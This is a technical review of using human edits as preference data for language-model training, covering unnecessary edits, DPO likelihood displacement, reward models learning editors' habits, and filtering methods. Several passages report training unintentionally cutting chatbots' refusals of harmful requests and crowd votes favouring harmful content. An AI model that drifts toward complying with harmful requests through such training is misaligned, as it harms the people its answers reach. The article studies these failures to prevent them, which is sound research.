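Ratings did better only after the adjustment. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing pairs, although that difference could be due to chance. The 2018 study calls the two methods comparable, so it gives only limited support for the claim that rankings are worse, but it shows that neither method is very reliable.

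The students found it hardest to compare translations that were similar, or similarly bad. In most edit pairs the two versions are similar, because the editor keeps much of the original wording. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same difficulty with chatbot answers. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 59% of cases (17 of 29). The researchers then tested their models only on pairs in which one answer had seemed much better.

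Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in an existing dataset, where one annotator rated the same reply three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the model had offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings "non-attitudes", meaning answers people give because the task requires one, not because they have an opinion. They add that judgments about clear differences in quality are probably much more stable.

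A token edit is similar to a non-attitude in that the editor makes a change because the task seems to demand one. Asking for edits instead of rankings therefore doesn't remove the problem of non-attitudes. It may reduce the problem, because an editor has to find something specific to change, while someone ranking two answers can simply click on one.

Unreliable rankings are also a poor reason to assume that the edited version is better. If people choose differently when asked again, the fairest label for the pair is close to a tie, but the rule used for edits records a clear win for the edited version.

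### Editors who change almost everything

An edit is stronger evidence that the new version is better if the editor would have left a good text alone. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) tested how often editors do this. They gave German translations of TED talks to ten students, most of them studying translation or interpreting. The students only marked errors in some sentences and corrected the translation in others.

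The students left 26.2% of the sentences unmarked when marking errors, but only 0.29% unchanged, or three of roughly a thousand, when correcting errors. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. The two tasks used different sentences, but the quality of the sentences was similar on an automatic measure.

Some of the difference was justified. Students couldn't mark a missing word or a problem with word order, so an unmarked sentence could still be faulty. Marking was also about five times faster, and some students may have marked too little. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the corrected sentences didn't need correction.

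The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many edit pairs might lack a necessary correction. Suppose 25 of 100 drafts are faultless. If editors change all 100, 25 of the pairs correct nothing. If they leave 20 of the faultless drafts alone, only 5 of the remaining 80 pairs correct nothing, about 6%. It is therefore a good sign that editors left 56.7% of the Russian translations unchanged, because they evidently didn't feel they had to change every sentence.

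Some corrections in the 2020 study mixed a needed change with an unneeded one, as in the parcel message. In a sentence about a thick forest, an editor correctly changed *dick* ("thick" or "fat") to *dicht* ("dense"). The editor also replaced *es war* ("it was") with the wordier *es handelte sich um*.

In another example, a speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. In the machine translation, "today" instead described when the speaker was looking. The editor changed the word to *täglich* ("daily"), so the sentence now meant that the speaker looked at the ocean's chemistry every day. Neither version is right, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the edited one.

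On average, though, the students' corrections brought the translations slightly closer to existing human translations. This measure probably underestimates the improvement, because a correct translation can use different words from the existing one.

### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues give a mathematical argument for treating edits as preferences. It doesn't require every edit to be an improvement. It requires only that people change worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, and in a particular proportion:

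q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two possible answers. q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y will turn it into y′, and π*(y | x) is the probability that an ideal model, π*, would write y. If the ideal model would write y′ three times as often as y, users should change y into y′ three times as often as they change y′ into y. Misra and colleagues call this the balance equation.

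The ideal model is one whose answers need little editing but which doesn't move too far from the model that wrote the drafts. If π_ref is that original model and c(y) is the average cost of editing y, then:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(−c(y)/β)

The number β sets how closely the ideal model must stay to the original one. (The prompt x is the same throughout, so it can be left out from here on.)

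An edit pair in which y′ beats y arises when the model writes y and the user changes it to y′. The probability of this is π_ref(y) × q(y′ | y). The opposite result arises when the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y, with probability π_ref(y′) × q(y | y′). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y′ wins:

odds = [π_ref(y) × q(y′ | y)] / [π_ref(y′) × q(y | y′)]

The balance equation lets us replace the two q terms with π* terms:

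odds = [π_ref(y) × π*(y′)] / [π_ref(y′) × π*(y)]

Substituting the formula for the ideal model then cancels both π_ref terms:

odds = e^((c(y) − c(y′))/β)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with −c(y)/β as the score of each answer. Misra and colleagues' printed result leaves out β, which changes only the scale of the scores. DPO relies on the same formula, so the result justifies using DPO on edit pairs, even though a person wrote one of the two texts.

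The derivation is sound, but it doesn't show that readers prefer the winning text. The score depends only on c, the average amount of editing, and c includes unnecessary edits as well as necessary ones. In this theory, the better answer is by definition the one people would edit less. The balance equation is also an assumption, which Misra and colleagues have not tested on people's edits.

### When both wordings are equally good

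Some unnecessary edits do no harm under the balance equation. Misra and colleagues imagine a user who turns any draft into one of several texts at random, with an extra chance of choosing the best one. This user often replaces one inferior text with another, but these changes happen equally often in both directions, so neither text gains an advantage.

Whether real edits cancel in this way depends on the editors' habits and on how often the model writes each version. Suppose A is "apologise" and B is "are sorry", and readers don't mind which one they get. The table shows three invented cases, each with 2,000 drafts.

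| Drafts with A | Drafts with B | Editors who change A to B | Editors who change B to A | Pairs that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| 1,800 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 360 of 400 (90%) |

In the first case, the edits cancel out. In the second, a reward model would learn to score B about 1.4 points higher, as if 80% of people preferred it, but the pairs show only that more editors habitually replace A than B. Those editors may have learned a rule at school or copied a supervisor's style.

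The 80% figure also excludes most of the editors' decisions. They left 1,500 of the 2,000 drafts alone, which suggests that they usually found either wording acceptable. An unchanged draft produces a pair of identical texts, so a model can't learn a preference from it. It can still serve as an example to imitate, which is how Berger and colleagues used their unchanged Russian translations.

In the third case, editors are as likely to change A to B as B to A, but B wins 90% of the pairs because the model writes A nine times as often. This is consistent with the theory. Under the balance equation, equal rates of change mean that the ideal model should use both wordings equally often, and B's high score makes up for its rarity in the drafts. But the 90% win rate doesn't show that 90% of readers prefer B.

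An uneven pattern of edits can also reflect a real difference in quality, as it may have when many of the Finnish students deleted the same pronouns. The counts alone can't distinguish a shared improvement from a shared habit, so someone has to ask readers which version is better.

With two wordings, the balance equation can fit almost any pattern of edits, because it treats whichever wording editors switch to more often as the better one. Three wordings can test it. Suppose editors change "start" to "begin" three times as often as the reverse, "begin" to "commence" three times as often, and "commence" to "start" three times as often. The ideal model would have to use "begin" three times as often as "start", "commence" nine times as often, and "start" 27 times as often as itself. No model can do that, so the equation must be false for these editors. People who mainly want to replace a word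 with a different one could plausibly edit in circles like this.

### When editing counts as a cost

When developers penalize answers by how much they were edited, unnecessary edits make long answers look worse, because editors have more words to change in a longer text.

In de Almeida's study, editors made an unnecessary change every 22 words on average. At that rate, an answer of 110 words would receive 5 unnecessary changes and one of 440 words would receive 20. Suppose the short answer also contains six errors, each fixed with one change, and the long one contains none. The short answer would then receive 11 changes in total and the long one 20. A model trained to treat fewer changes as better would favor the short answer, despite its errors.

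Misra and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by dividing the edit distance by the length of the response. The short answer's edit distance is then 10 points per 100 words and the long one's is about 4.5, which ranks them correctly. But dividing by length rewards padding. If the model stretched the short answer to 440 words without correcting any of its six errors, its edit distance would fall from 10 to about 6 points per 100 words.

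### Where ownership can enter

An editor's attachment to their own text can affect training data in different ways, depending on how the developer gets the label.

If the developer assumes that the edited version is better, the label is the same even if the editor dislikes the result. Ownership can matter only before the editor submits the text, for instance by making them less willing to undo a change that didn't work. The greater risk with this method is the token edit, which is labeled better even if the editor never thought it was an improvement.

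When editors rate their own versions, an ownership effect can enter the data directly. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes how 18 trained writers edited 1,057 machine-written paragraphs, making about eight changes to each. After finishing a paragraph, the writer scored both the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. The scores were partly meant to help writers recognise their own improvements and stay motivated, which gave them little encouragement to report that an edit made no difference. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* later used this collection of edits.

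Chakrabarty and colleagues trained some of their reward models to predict these scores. If writers overrated their own versions, those models learned from inflated numbers. But the edits were mostly good. When writers ranked versions of paragraphs they hadn't edited, without knowing which was which, they put the human-edited version first 65% of the time, ahead of the original and a model-edited version. This supports ranking the edited version above the original in most cases, but it doesn't show whether the writers' scores exaggerated the improvement.

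Expecting to edit a response can also affect which of two responses an annotator chooses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, for image tasks, annotators chose the better response and could then correct inaccuracies in it. Annotators who expect to edit the response they choose have a reason to pick the one that is easier to edit or to make their own.

For example, one response might explain a tax rule thoroughly but include a figure that takes twenty minutes to check. The other might be vague and contain nothing to check. An annotator in a hurry could choose the vague response and change two words. If the developer then ranks the three texts as edited > chosen > rejected, both versions of the vague response rank above the thorough one, although a reader might have preferred the thorough one even if its figure was wrong.

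This bias would be harder to notice than an inflated score, because the choice looks like an ordinary comparison. Making the edit optional, as Meta did for image tasks, should weaken the incentive, and having someone else do the editing should remove most of it. No published experiment seems to have measured the size of the bias. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups of annotators the same pairs and telling only one group that they would have to edit the response they chose.

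## What do unnecessary edits do to the trained model?

The effect depends on the training method. A model trained to imitate lightly edited text may mostly learn to copy, and a reward model may learn to favor editors' habits of wording. Training with DPO on a pair of nearly identical texts can make both less likely, including the preferred one. But small edits can be very good training data if they fix something that matters.

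### Learning to copy

Supervised fine-tuning treats every word of the edited version as a target, including the words that the editor kept. This matters most for a model trained to edit, which receives a prompt, a draft and some criticism and has to produce the edited version. If editors keep 97 of every 100 words, copying the draft predicts the next word correctly 97% of the time. Unless the model can predict where an editor would change the draft, copying is the best prediction at every position. A model that always outputs its best prediction then returns the draft unchanged, even if every editor in the training data changed something.

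This may be what happened with HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the edits, and it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even though the criticism pointed out clear problems. They suspect the model learned to copy as a shortcut because people's edits kept most of the original text. Token edits should make the problem worse, since the model can't predict from the prompt or the criticism where an editor will make one.

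To stop its edit model from returning responses unchanged, HelpSteer3 trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or the unchanged response, then used it for reinforcement learning. This stopped the copying. But the unchanged response lost every comparison it appeared in, so this training could also teach a model that any change is better than none. That lesson was reasonable for HelpSteer3 because every response had a known flaw. If the drafts were already good, the same training could produce a model that makes unnecessary edits.

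A chatbot that answers users directly has no draft to copy. If it wrote the original drafts, it already tends to produce most of the words in the edited versions, so training on those versions mainly teaches it the changes. Suppose editors, out of habit, replace "apologise" with "are sorry" in 600 of 1,000 messages and leave it in the other 400. A model that learns these proportions and always picks the more common wording will write "are sorry" every time.

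### What DPO does with nearly identical texts

For a winning text W and a losing text L, the DPO loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(W)/π_ref(W)) − ln(π(L)/π_ref(L))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is a scaling factor, often 0.1. The first term in the square brackets measures how much more likely the winner has become, and the second does the same for the loser. The loss falls as the first term minus the second grows.

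Suppose an annotator changes "We apologise for the delay" to "We apologise for the wait". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The first four words are the same in both versions, so only the last word can make one version more probable than the other. The table shows invented probabilities for that word before training and after two possible training runs.

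| Last word | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" (winner) | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| "delay" (loser) | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| "inconvenience" | 15% | 20% | 80% |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Before training, "wait" was a third as likely as "delay". After either run it is twice as likely as "delay", so the ratio of the two has grown sixfold. The expression in square brackets is therefore ln 6, or about 1.79, in both cases. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.608. But in the second run "wait" is half as likely as it was before training, and the model mostly writes a word that appears in neither text.

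Researchers use the term likelihood displacement for this effect, in which the winning text becomes less likely even though the loss falls. It does little harm here because "inconvenience" is also acceptable. If an editor had corrected "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the same changes in likelihood could lead the model to write "Wednesday". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found that DPO tends to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct.

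DPO doesn't account for how much better the preferred text is than the rejected one. According to the formula in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), each pair's weight depends only on β and on how far training has already separated the two texts, so every pair starts with the same weight.

### Why the winning text can become less likely

A language model represents words as lists of numbers rather than storing a separate probability for each word, and similar words tend to have similar lists. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" strengthens whatever distinguishes the two words, not the negative meaning they share.

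In an invented example, each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how plain it is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 1), so the training step favors plain words regardless of how negative they are. Each word's score changes in proportion to its dot product with (0, 1), which is 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". "Yes" gains the most, although it means the opposite of what the developer wanted.

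In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived a general version of this result for a simplified model and then observed the effect in real models. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In other cases the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter.

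Their second experiment is closer to the problem of unnecessary edits. They wanted two chatbots to refuse harmful requests more often, so they had each one write two responses to every request and labeled refusal as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Most pairs therefore trained the chatbots to prefer one acceptable refusal over another. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

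Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement when they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance, which would include many edit pairs, cause displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations of the two texts predicted it well.

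This result doesn't show that edit pairs are safe, though. UltraFeedback pairs responses that different models wrote separately, so even its most similar pairs probably differ more than a draft and a version with one word changed.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used nearly identical pairs to train models to extract facts from text as structured records. Each losing record was a copy of the correct one with a small error, such as a wrong label, so every difference mattered. Even so, when the task was to label messages between patients and clinicians, DPO made four of six models less accurate than fine-tuning alone had. Fodeh and colleagues then added a penalty whenever the model gave a low probability to a unit of the correct record. With this penalty, all six models improved on fine-tuning alone by 1.3 to 6.6 points.

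Researchers haven't agreed on a general remedy. One option is a loss term that rewards the model for keeping the winning text likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppresses displacement. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. In its tests, adding the term to DPO roughly halved its scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot responses.

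### How a habit becomes a reward

A reward model can learn from any difference that helps it identify the preferred version. Real corrections vary. An editor may change Tuesday to Thursday in one message, Thursday to Tuesday in the next and a price in a third. To learn why those versions are better, the reward model would need to compare each message with the shop's records. But if the editors also replace "apologise" with "are sorry" in every message, the reward model can identify the preferred version from that change alone.

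If no editor makes the opposite change, nothing in the pairs limits how strongly the reward model favors "are sorry". The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, 0.13 when the gap is 2, and 0.05 when it is 3. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until the developer stops training or limits the gap in some other way. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward "are sorry", whether or not the day is right.

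No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of unnecessary human edits, but one comes close using responses from two models. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) pairs responses from a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B, with responses from a weaker one, Mistral-7B, and labels the same pairs in two ways. In one version, a reward model chose the preferred response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always labeled as preferred, just as the edited version always was for Llama 3.

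They then trained two small Llama models on each version with DPO and tested them on four measures of chatbot quality. Both models improved on all four with judged labels, but six of the eight scores fell with fixed labels. On AlpacaEval, for instance, the newer Llama model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 14% to 20% with judged labels but fell to 10% with fixed ones. The models trained on fixed labels also picked up Gemma's style, including its emojis. An edited text usually differs less from its original than these responses differed from each other, so labeling edit pairs by a fixed rule may have a smaller effect.

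### Rewards for individual words

If a single label for a whole text is too crude, a developer could reward only the parts that changed. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that scores each token and averages the scores. Unchanged tokens should score the same in both versions, so when the versions are the same length, those scores cancel out and training concentrates on the edit.

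This separates changed words from unchanged ones, but not necessary changes from unnecessary ones. In the parcel message, the reward model has to give a higher combined score to "Thursday" and "are sorry" than to "Tuesday" and "apologise". It can do this by rewarding the correct day, the new apology or both, and the loss is the same. Across many messages, "Thursday" will be right in some and wrong in others, while "are sorry" always appears in the preferred version. The reward model could therefore learn to reward the unnecessary change more than the necessary one.

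Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes "the edits inherently improve a response". They propose it for human annotators, but in their experiment the language model Claude-2 made the edits. Training on these edits raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.5% to 51.2%. Scoring individual units raised it to 51.6%, but the extra 0.4 points could be chance. Claude also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect Claude's preference for its own style.

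### Learning from edits to an older system

Edits can also go out of date. Human editing is expensive, so a company may want to train its newest model on edits that people made to an older system's output. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon's translation service in *StalePO*. They wanted to improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, using about 24,000 Hindi translations from an older system, each with a human-edited version.

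The edited versions were closer to the older system's wording than to the newer model's. Their average translation edit rate (the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by the second text's length) was 0.426 against the older system's translations and 0.517 against the newer model's. Dhaipule and colleagues describe the edited versions as usually worse overall than what the newer model could write by itself, but better in a few respects, such as style.

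They used a classifier to keep only edits that made formal wording more conversational, replaced passive constructions with active ones or standardised punctuation. The company's style guide called for conversational Hindi, so the edits that made the text more conversational were necessary. Under many other guidelines, most of the kept edits would be preferential.

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 5,000 new translations against seven criteria, including style, fluency and accuracy. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with the newer model before this training.

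| Training method | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the edited versions | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

StalePO is a modified training objective with three parts. The first lowers the probability of both the original and the edited version, but lowers the original's more, so the model learns what distinguishes them without becoming more likely to produce either. The second adds a penalty if the newer model's own translation becomes less likely than it was before training. The third accounts for how far the model's predictions have shifted at each position in the text, not just over the whole text. Each part alone changed the overall pass rate by less than one point. The first two together raised it by 7.4 points, and all three raised it by 14.9.

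The model trained with StalePO sometimes went further than the editors had. For example, the style guide called for the English word "enter" in Hindi script, and the model used it where the human editors had kept a formal Hindi word. The model had apparently learned the direction of the edits and not just their exact wording.

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the translations and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. They also confirmed a 3.5-point loss of accuracy, mostly because the model left short passages untranslated. Dhaipule and colleagues think the model simplified text where it shouldn't have, so even a useful change of style can do harm if the model applies it too widely.

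Another experiment used 10,000 Turkish translations that were not selected for particular kinds of edit. StalePO gained 4.6 points, and DPO again gained nothing. The smaller gain may be due to the lack of selection, but the newer model was also already better at Turkish. No translators checked these results.

A developer who judged models by their similarity to the human edits would have picked the wrong training method. On BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, the model trained to imitate the edited versions gained 8.4 points, while the one trained with StalePO scored lowest.

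The exact gains are uncertain because each method had only one training run. The experiment doesn't show that unnecessary edits caused DPO to fail, since every edit was also out of date, which is the situation StalePO is designed for. If the edited versions are clearly better than what the model would write, StalePO's developers recommend methods that imitate them.

### When small edits work well

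Two studies suggest that pairs with small, deliberate differences can be better training data than pairs of separately written responses. In the first, CH-Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own step-by-step revisions of passages that annotators disliked. Four people compared responses from the trained models, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

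| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Final revisions, imitation only | 1377 |
| Ordinary rankings of two responses | 1465 |
| Pairs showing only the first revision | 1525 |
| Pairs of the original and the final revision | 1612 |
| Pairs showing each revision separately | 1634 |

The gap between ratings of 1634 and 1465 means people would prefer the first model's response about 73% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true gap could be from 4 to 247 points. The top two ratings are too close to show which kind of revision pair is better. Collecting the comments took annotators only 9% longer than ranking alone.

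CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail catastrophically on pairs that showed one revision at a time. They tried four training objectives on each kind of data. For the revision pairs, they chose one that makes both texts less likely, as the first part of StalePO does. That objective comes from the second study, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024).

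In that study, GPT-4 Turbo revised 32,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing as little as possible. For comparison, it also answered the same prompts from scratch. The researchers trained the Llama model to prefer either the revisions or the new answers over its own responses. They then tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the largest gain or smallest loss, in percentage points, at any stage of training. "Anchored" training is a version of their alternative to DPO that explicitly makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely.

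| Winning text | DPO | Anchored training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The same strong model wrote both kinds of winning text, so the quality of the writer doesn't explain the difference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that most changes in a revision are improvements, while two separate answers also differ in many irrelevant ways. On a later set of questions, revisions again did better than new answers, but DPO gained nearly as much from the revisions as anchored training did (5.05 points against 5.95).

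Turning an original response into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, and some of these changes were unnecessary. In one example, a user asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. The revision corrected the number of Paris restaurants from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training can evidently succeed even if some of the preferred texts contain unnecessary edits.

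### What makes a small edit useful

A small edit is useful if it improves something that readers or guidelines care about. Huang and Goyal's measure of a pair's quality, DCRM, captures this by dividing the improvement by the amount of change:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

In this formula, r is the difference between the two texts' scores from a reward model, e is the edit distance in sub-word units, and p is the difference between the log probabilities the original model assigns to the two texts. If two wordings are equally good, r is 0 and so is DCRM, however small the edit. If correcting a day raises the score by 2, with e and p both equal to 1, DCRM is about 0.13. A rewrite that raises the score by the same amount, but with an e of 200 and a p of 20, has a DCRM below 0.002.

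Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce better models, with a correlation of 0.59. However, DCRM is only as reliable as the reward model it uses. If that model has learned to favor "are sorry", an unnecessary edit would get a high value.

The model also needs enough information to learn when to make the change. Changing Tuesday to Thursday can teach the model to check the delivery records if the prompt includes them, but may teach it to guess if the prompt leaves them out, as with the laboratory results that doctors added to drafted notes.

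No published study appears to have trained a model on edit pairs with a known share of token edits. Jeong and colleagues came closest by varying how many unsupported additions they removed from simulated doctors' edits, but unsupported additions are a different problem from token edits. HelpSteer3 includes thousands of known bad edits, but always as the rejected text, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to prefer them.

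Researchers could test the effect of unnecessary edits without knowing the editors' motives, because a model is trained only on the text. They could take pairs with verified corrections, replace 0%, 25% or 50% of them with pairs that differ only by a synonym, and train the same model on each mixture. The synonym swaps should always go in the same direction in one version of the experiment and in both directions in another. The results would show whether random token edits merely waste data and whether shared habits do more harm.

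## How can unnecessary edits be detected and prevented?

A developer can look for unnecessary edits by examining the edited texts, recording how editors work, or asking other people to judge the edits. Software can check every edit pair cheaply but often can't determine whether the text needed the change. Other people's judgments are better evidence but cost more, so it makes sense to collect them for only a sample.

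### Filtering by size

The simplest method is to discard very small edits. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which volunteers wrote and edited prompts and answers in 65 languages for training chatbots. The researchers kept an edited example only if its prompt and answer together differed from the original by at least five single-character changes. About 65,000 edited examples met this condition.

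The threshold was meant to keep duplicates out of the dataset, and it suits that purpose. As a filter for unnecessary edits, it would discard some necessary edits and keep some unnecessary ones. In the parcel message, changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" takes two character changes, while changing "apologise" to "are sorry" takes eight. If each were the only change in its message, the filter would discard the correction and keep the reworded apology. It would also discard an edit that inserted "not" into a warning about a medicine, which takes four changes including the space.

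A higher threshold would filter out more synonym swaps, but also more corrections of names, dates and doses. Counting the changed words or measuring the change as a percentage of the text has the same weakness.

### Sorting edits by what they change

Jeong and colleagues instead sorted edits by content. They wanted to remove edits that a model can't usefully learn from, rather than unnecessary edits, but much of their method could serve both purposes.

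The researchers started with consultation notes that doctors had edited. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an addition that the model's inputs did not support. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimate that over 45% of the notes contained an unsupported addition. With so few notes checked, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The calculation also leaves out any unsupported additions that the language model missed.

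The researchers asked three questions about each single-intent edit: whether it changed the medical content or only the style, whether the model's inputs supported a change to the content, and whether it was an edit most clinicians would make ("global") or one that reflected one person's preferences ("personal").

Real patients' notes usually can't be published for privacy reasons, and no public collection of such edits existed, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft, first for content and then for style, to match the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

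GPT-5.5 was also the tagger. It received the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes, split the changes into single-intent edits, and answered the three questions about each edit. The table compares its answers with those of clinical experts. The figures for the second question come from drafts by one of the three models, and agreement was similar for the other two (75% and 80%).

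| Question | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content or style? | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Supported by the inputs? | 78% (117 of 150) | 63% |
| Most clinicians or one person? | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

On the third question, the tagger agreed with the experts about half the time. Random answers would have done about as well, because the researchers had picked a sample that the tagger had divided almost evenly, into 13 global and 12 personal edits. The experts also often disagreed with each other. Having people do all the tagging would be slow, since 75 expert judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

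### Reversing the unwanted edits

Jeong and colleagues reversed individual edits, because discarding every summary with an unsupported addition would have lost the good edits too. They deleted unwanted additions, restored unwanted deletions and put the original wording back where an unwanted edit had replaced it. GPT-5.5 then repaired any broken sentences, though skipping this step made little difference to the results.

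They trained each of three models to imitate either the fully edited summaries or the filtered ones. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The first measure is the overlap in medical terms with the clinician's own summary, with a maximum of 1. The second is the share of claims that the patient's earlier notes support, and the third is an automatic accuracy rating from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Overlap with clinician | Supported claims | Accuracy |
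|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Unsupported edits reversed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but much less accurate. Reversing the unsupported edits kept nearly all of the gain in similarity and avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The other two models also became less accurate when trained on all the edits. When the researchers reversed only some of the unsupported edits, the claims became steadily better supported as the share reversed increased, while the overlap with clinicians' summaries hardly changed.

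Nurse practitioners checked the summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the summaries from the model trained on all edits to be less well supported by the notes than the original model's in eight cases and better supported in two. When the model was trained with unsupported edits reversed, they judged its summaries to be less well supported than the original model's in one case, equally well supported in six and better supported in three.

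Jeong and colleagues also tried reversing the personal edits. For two of the three models, this gave the best-supported summaries, but the overlap with clinicians' summaries improved less than when the personal edits stayed in. The models had evidently learned something useful from some edits tagged "personal". This is unsurprising because the tagger is so unreliable on this question, and StalePO's gains from stylistic edits also show that a change of style can be worth learning. The nurse practitioners judged the version with reversed edits better in five cases, equal in one and worse in four.

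The artificial edits limit what we can learn from the experiment about token edits. GPT-5.5 changed each draft to match a real summary, so none of its changes were made just to look diligent. It also tagged its own edits, which might have made the tagging easier, but the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering.

A developer could adapt the method by giving the tagger the editing guidelines and asking whether each change was needed to follow them. In the parcel message, the tagger would keep "Thursday" and restore "apologise". The resulting pair would differ only in the day, so training on it would no longer favour the new apology. The tagger would need the delivery records to check which day was right. It could also misclassify a meaningful change as a synonym, such as replacing "may" with "must", which can alter someone's legal duties. No published experiment seems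 to have used a tagger in this way.

### Finding editors' habits

An editor's habits are easier to find by comparing their edits with other editors' than by reading edits one at a time. Suppose an editor received 60 drafts with "apologise" and changed 45 of them to "are sorry", but never changed "are sorry" in the 40 drafts that used it. If other editors change either wording about 5% of the time, this editor almost certainly has a personal preference. The developer should compare rates as well as counts, since an editor can only replace a wording that appears in the drafts they receive.

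This comparison misses habits that all the editors share. It also misses token edits that follow no pattern, such as a synonym in one text and a moved comma in the next. The share of drafts that each editor changes may be more informative about those patternless edits, if the developer gives everyone similar drafts.

Comparing editors also requires several people doing the same kind of work. In the Aya project, a single volunteer made all the contributions in Zulu and another made all those in Sindhi, so there was nobody to compare them with. One person's habits can affect a lot of data. One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples in which the prompt was a passage of text and the answer was its continuation, with no instruction to continue it.

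Counting changes by hand works only if the developer knows what to count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) describes a way to find unexpected patterns in ordinary preference data. For each pair of responses, the method converts both to lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using an average of four out of 32 features. A language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

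They applied this to seven datasets. In one, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators had described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that annotators disliked these remarks for being irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability.

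On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, users often voted against refusals and for harmful content. To correct for this, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% with the original labels, and its overall performance did not decline.

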